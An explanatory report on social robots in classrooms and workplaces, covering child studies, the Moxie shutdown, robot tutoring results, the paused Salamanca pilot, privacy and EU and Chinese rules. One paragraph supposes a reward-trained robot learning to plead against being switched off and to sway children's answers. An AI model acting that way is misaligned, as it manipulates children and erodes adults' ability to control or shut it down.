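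The effect is modest and the samples are small. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children alongside other children, because it is hard to get children to act convincingly, so we don't know whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought in the robots and treated them as fellow participants, and a school's robot would get authority from the adults who introduced it in the same way.

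Adults may be less resistant than this result suggests. An earlier experiment with four NAOs also found that adults ignored them, but the robots were small, and adults might take more notice of one their own size. Vollmer and colleagues cite evidence that a robot people trust can sway their judgement when the right answer is unclear. It is often unclear to a teacher whether a quiet pupil needs help.

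If a robot learns from children's approval, their willingness to agree with it will distort what it learns. Suppose 40% of pupils like it when the robot joins in their conversations and the rest dislike it (these figures are invented). The robot asks each pupil whether joining in was all right and adds that it thought so. If a quarter of the pupils who dislike this say yes anyway, recorded approval rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%, a majority in favour of a habit that most pupils dislike. A designer could reduce the problem by having the robot ask neutrally, or by having a person ask when the robot is out of the room.

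### Toddlers and a robot classmate

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, studied toddlers' relationship with a robot for much longer. They put QRIO, a humanoid about the size of a NAO, in a university nursery in San Diego for 45 sessions over five months. About a dozen toddlers could come and go as they liked. Each session lasted around 50 minutes, until the battery ran low and the robot lay down as if to sleep.

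Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched 15 of the sessions on video and used a dial to rate the quality of the interaction. Their ratings rose steadily over the first 27 sessions. At first QRIO had many skills but hardly responded to the children, since a toddler had usually gone by the time the robot waved. From the eleventh session it giggled whenever anyone touched its head, and the researchers credit this simple reflex with a breakthrough. They then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions. In six of these it danced to the same song 20 times, and interest dropped within minutes. When they restored its full range of behaviour for the last three sessions, the ratings recovered.

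The researchers conclude that the toddlers came to treat QRIO more as a peer than as a toy. They mainly compared where on the body the children touched the robot with where they touched one another. The two patterns were unrelated at the start and almost identical by the end. However, the percentages reported for deliberate touches between toddlers are consistent with a total of only 17 touches, a small sample for this comparison.

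The children's other behaviour is more persuasive. They were rough with a lifeless toy that looked like QRIO, but never with QRIO itself. They ignored a teddy bear that earlier groups had hugged. When QRIO lay down, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night", and when it fell, they helped it up. Still, the study covered only one nursery and had no comparison class, and a human operator sent the robot a brief instruction about every two minutes.

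Daily contact with QRIO changed the toddlers' behaviour a good deal, but the robot did not learn social behaviour from them. Its giggle came from its programmers, and the operator's attempts to help it dance better failed.

The researchers advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry when the robot QRIO fell, because its reflexes protected it. The teachers instead taught the children to be careful with QRIO, so that they wouldn't learn that pushing each other over was acceptable. Nobody tested whether rough play with a robot leads to rough play with other children, so a school would have to choose a rule without that evidence.

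### A robot in a closet

Older children can explain what they think a robot is. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. It showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An adult then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. The protest was scripted and the researchers were controlling Robovie remotely, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

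| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Nobody should be able to sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Across all ages, 54% of the children objected to putting the robot, Robovie, in the closet. Almost all objected to putting a person there, and none objected to putting a broom there. Most thought it was fine to own or sell Robovie, so they did not simply mistake it for a human being. When asked whether it was alive, 38% said it was somewhere between alive and not alive, or would not choose.

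Some of the children's objections may have been shallow. When Kahn and colleagues counted only children who also gave a moral reason, such as fairness, and applied it to countries with other customs, the share fell to 31% for the robot, compared with 74% for a person. The interview also came straight after a staged appeal for sympathy. But the result extends beyond remote-controlled robots with good scripts. In Shen's (2015) *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, 120 children and teenagers watched an adult use a book to hit either a commercially available humanoid robot or a similar character on a screen. Most thought this was wrong, and more did when the robot was hit. A body therefore seems to strengthen children's concern, as it strengthened other reactions in the experiments on physical presence.

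Such concern could get in the way of teaching a robot. Robovie deliberately got the colour of each child's shoes wrong. All the children remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58% had not corrected it. Many of those children said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. The Plymouth system treated silence as approval, so with pupils like these it would have stored the mistake as a good answer.

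A robot rewarded for staying in use could also learn to plead not to be switched off. If a child hesitates to switch it off after it says it is scared, its program will assign a higher expected reward to saying so, whether or not the robot has anything like feelings. A school could prevent this fairly easily by blocking such sentences and letting only adults switch the robot off.

### When a robot is withdrawn

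In December 2024 Embodied, the American company that made Moxie, a companion robot for young children, announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so even undamaged robots would lose their main function. Parents posted videos of children crying, and the company supplied a letter to help parents explain the news. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from a home computer.

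Videos posted by parents show that a company's finances can end a child's relationship with a robot at short notice. This differs from losing a classmate who moves away but can still write, or a teacher who can say goodbye before leaving. Because parents chose which videos to post, the videos can't show how many children were upset or for how long.

The proposal to raise robots in schools relies on robots spending a long time with the same people, and the better this works, the more pupils may mind losing the robot when the contract ends. Retraining could also upset them, though less, if the robot came back after the holidays with different habits or no memory of a child's name. A school could require that the robot be able to run without the maker's servers, and could tell pupils from the start how long it will stay.

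### What pupils gain

Classroom robots do seem to help pupils learn. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, collected 146 studies in which a physical robot taught cognitive skills such as vocabulary or mathematics. For the 78 studies with a comparison group, they calculated

d = (average score with the robot − average score without it) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.

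| Comparison | d |
|---|---|
| Robot compared with no teaching | 0.75 |
| Robot assisting a teacher, compared with a human teacher | 0.88 |
| Robot replacing the teacher, compared with a human teacher | −0.06 |

A d of 0.88 is a very large effect for teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with a teacher and a robot scores higher than about 81% of pupils in the comparison group.

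Pupils taught by the Salamanca robot alone learned much more than pupils who got no teaching, and about as much as those with a human teacher. The robot had an advantage over ordinary lessons only when a teacher was also present. These figures don't support the report in the Hindustan Times that robots improved learning only when a teacher was present.

Gains in a school may be smaller than 0.88, because De Winter and colleagues included studies that did not assign pupils at random and gave small studies the same weight as large ones. A robot also gives the teacher extra help, and a second adult or a tablet might provide some of the same benefit. De Winter and colleagues call the evidence that robots beat tablets contentious, and note that the novelty of a robot usually wears off quickly. They also cite an experiment in which a robot with a lot of social behaviour taught less effectively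 than one without it. More human-like manners may therefore make a robot a worse tutor, at least when they distract pupils from the lesson.

The review left out studies of social skills and well-being, so it provides no evidence on whether a robot helps pupils make friends. Its results also don't depend on the robots themselves learning anything, so a school could get the benefits of a robot assistant from one that never changes and keeps no record of its pupils.

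### Sally in Salamanca

The school board in Salamanca, a town of about 6,000 people on Seneca Nation territory in western New York, agreed in June 2026 to buy a humanoid robot and an AI avatar from the company Realbotix, according to *Salamanca High School plans humanoid robot teaching assistant* (2026). The robot, Sally, cost $57,590. It had silicone skin and long brown hair and could move its face, head and arms, but its legs did not work. NDTV's *Meet Sally, AI-Powered Humanoid Robot To Help Teach High School Students* (2026) reports that it was to help in coding, robotics and AI classes for the two oldest year groups, prompting pupils to work out answers for themselves. The avatar would be available to pupils online at any hour.

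The district announced the pilot on 10 July, and objections came quickly. *Teachers Reject Humanoid Robot Classroom Trial* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Lacey Pihlblad, president of the local teachers' association, asked about the software's security and what it would record and store. She thought a lifelike robot would dehumanise education and said her union would seek protections concerning AI in its next contract. Some Native American residents called the plan "culturally tone deaf". Others objected that the robot's maker, Realbotix, has a sibling company that produces sex dolls. Realbotix denied any link between the dolls and the school project.

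Gould (2026) reports in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* that the district had paused the plan by 27 July, after a public outcry and concern from the state's education commissioner. The state teachers' union responded by asking for statewide limits on AI in schools, with extra protection against humanoid robots. Beam (2026) reports in *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold* that the district cited "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with the state education department. Privacy was the official reason, but probably not the only one. The plan was still on hold on 24 August, when Norden (2026) discussed it in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI*, in the British magazine Tes.

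No pupil had yet had a lesson with Sally, so the pause does not show that the robot had misused anyone's data. The district had promised that it would run offline, record no sound or video, collect no personal information and send nothing back to Realbotix. These limits might have satisfied parents, but they would also have kept Sally from learning much from the pupils, which would have ruled out the kind of education that advocates of social learning have in mind for robots.

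Other schools have gone ahead. Ticong (2026) reports in *Students Meet $500K ChatGPT Robots in New Classroom AI Test* that Altus Schools in San Diego spent half a million dollars on humanoids that run on ChatGPT.

### Why learning means recording

A robot that adapts to a pupil has to store some data about that pupil, but how much depends on the method. The Plymouth tutor stored only the state of a game and the teacher's decisions. The Pepper robot that greeted people needed camera images, and Tega needed readings of each child's face.

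Learning manners would require more recording. People often react late, as the coffee robot's customers did, so a program would have to keep recent video at all times to connect a grimace with its cause. A school robot would also have to listen to a lot of gossip to catch the one sentence that explained its mistake. If it recorded for six hours a day through a 190-day school year, it would collect 1,140 hours.

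A family can refuse a reading lesson with Tega, but consent is difficult with the corridor robot because its camera records whoever walks past. To leave out a child whose parents object, the robot would first have to recognise that child, which means holding the kind of data the parents may be worried about. Recording only in a marked room, as in the San Diego nursery, would be simpler, but the robot would then miss most of school life.

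Some learning methods make it easier to remove a child's data later. The Plymouth developers could remove one child's influence by deleting that child's examples, and Tega's developers could do it by deleting the child's table. A neural network mixes what it learned from everyone into the same weights, and deleting the recordings leaves those weights unchanged. The developers would have to retrain the network without that child's data and replace any copies already on other robots.

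Developers can reduce the privacy risk by processing video inside the robot and keeping only the numerical data they need. But they can't always tell in advance which details matter, and discarding the video makes it harder to find out later why a robot has learned a bad habit.

### Recording people at work

Companies already record workers to teach robots physical jobs. In 2024 Tesla advertised for people to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets so that its humanoid could learn from their movements. In 2025 the start-up Build AI released a large collection of video from cameras worn on factory workers' heads. NVIDIA's first-person video and the recordings of people steering robots by remote control serve the same purpose.

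A factory worker told to wear a camera during an ordinary shift may find it hard to refuse, unlike someone hired to demonstrate movements, who knows that recording is the job. The employer could also use the video to see how often the worker stops to rest. The camera records colleagues who never agreed to be filmed. Workers may also be helping to build a machine that will do their job, usually without any share of the profits.

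First-person video could be good for teaching robots social behaviour, because it shows how a person steps aside or waits for a colleague to finish. This also makes it intrusive. A company could blur faces and remove the sound if it wanted to teach only hand movements, but it would need the faces and sound to teach manners.

### What the EU's ban on reading emotions removes

Even with everyone's consent, some of these methods would be illegal in a European school or office. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover systems that infer emotions from the meaning of written words.

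The Act distinguishes an emotion from an expression and from a physical state. Software may detect that someone is smiling, but not go on to conclude that they are happy. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. Applied to the robots described so far, and assuming that all of them worked in a school or office, the ban would probably work out like this:

| What the robot learns from | Example | Probable position |
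|---|---|---|
| A teacher's button presses | Plymouth tutor | Allowed |
| Someone taking its hand | Pepper | Allowed |
| What people say about a mistake | Coffee robot | Allowed, if the program ignores tone of voice |
| A frown that lowers the reward | Corridor robot | Doubtful |
| How engaged a child's face looks | Tega | Banned |

The frown is a doubtful case because the program could register it as only an eyebrow movement. But the designer penalized frowns because they signal annoyance, and a regulator could reasonably call that inferring emotion. Tega is a clearer case because the Commission's guidelines list inferring pupils' interest and attention as an example of what schools may not do.

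The ban also affects robots with built-in concern for others. Byrnes's sympathy reward and homeostatic coupling with a pupil both depend on an estimate of how the pupil feels. In a European school, designers could base that estimate on pain or on what the pupil says, but not on a sad face. Robots built on general vision and language models can describe a pupil as upset even if nobody designed them to, so their developers would have to prevent this.

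Whether the ban applies depends on the place as well as the method. A robot like Sota could read shoppers' faces in a European mall but not shop assistants' faces, because the assistants are at work. The World Economic Forum's proposal for hospitals and schools would conflict with the ban in schools and among hospital staff. The medical exception would not apply, because improving a robot's manners is not a medical purpose.

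How much the ban would limit a robot's learning is debatable. It removes the signals that people give without effort, which were the main attraction of learning from reactions. But those signals were a poor source of information, and a robot that understands speech could learn more from explanations. It would then depend on people being willing to explain themselves, and would learn very little from pupils who politely say nothing.

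China has regulated emotional relationships between people and AI since July 2026, when its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. That definition would include a talking companion robot but not a warehouse arm. The draft required providers to remind users that they were dealing with a machine, to step in when someone became dependent on it, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It also required separate consent before a provider could train a model on users' conversations. Under the draft, a robot meant to form lasting friendships with pupils and learn from them would need both kinds of consent.
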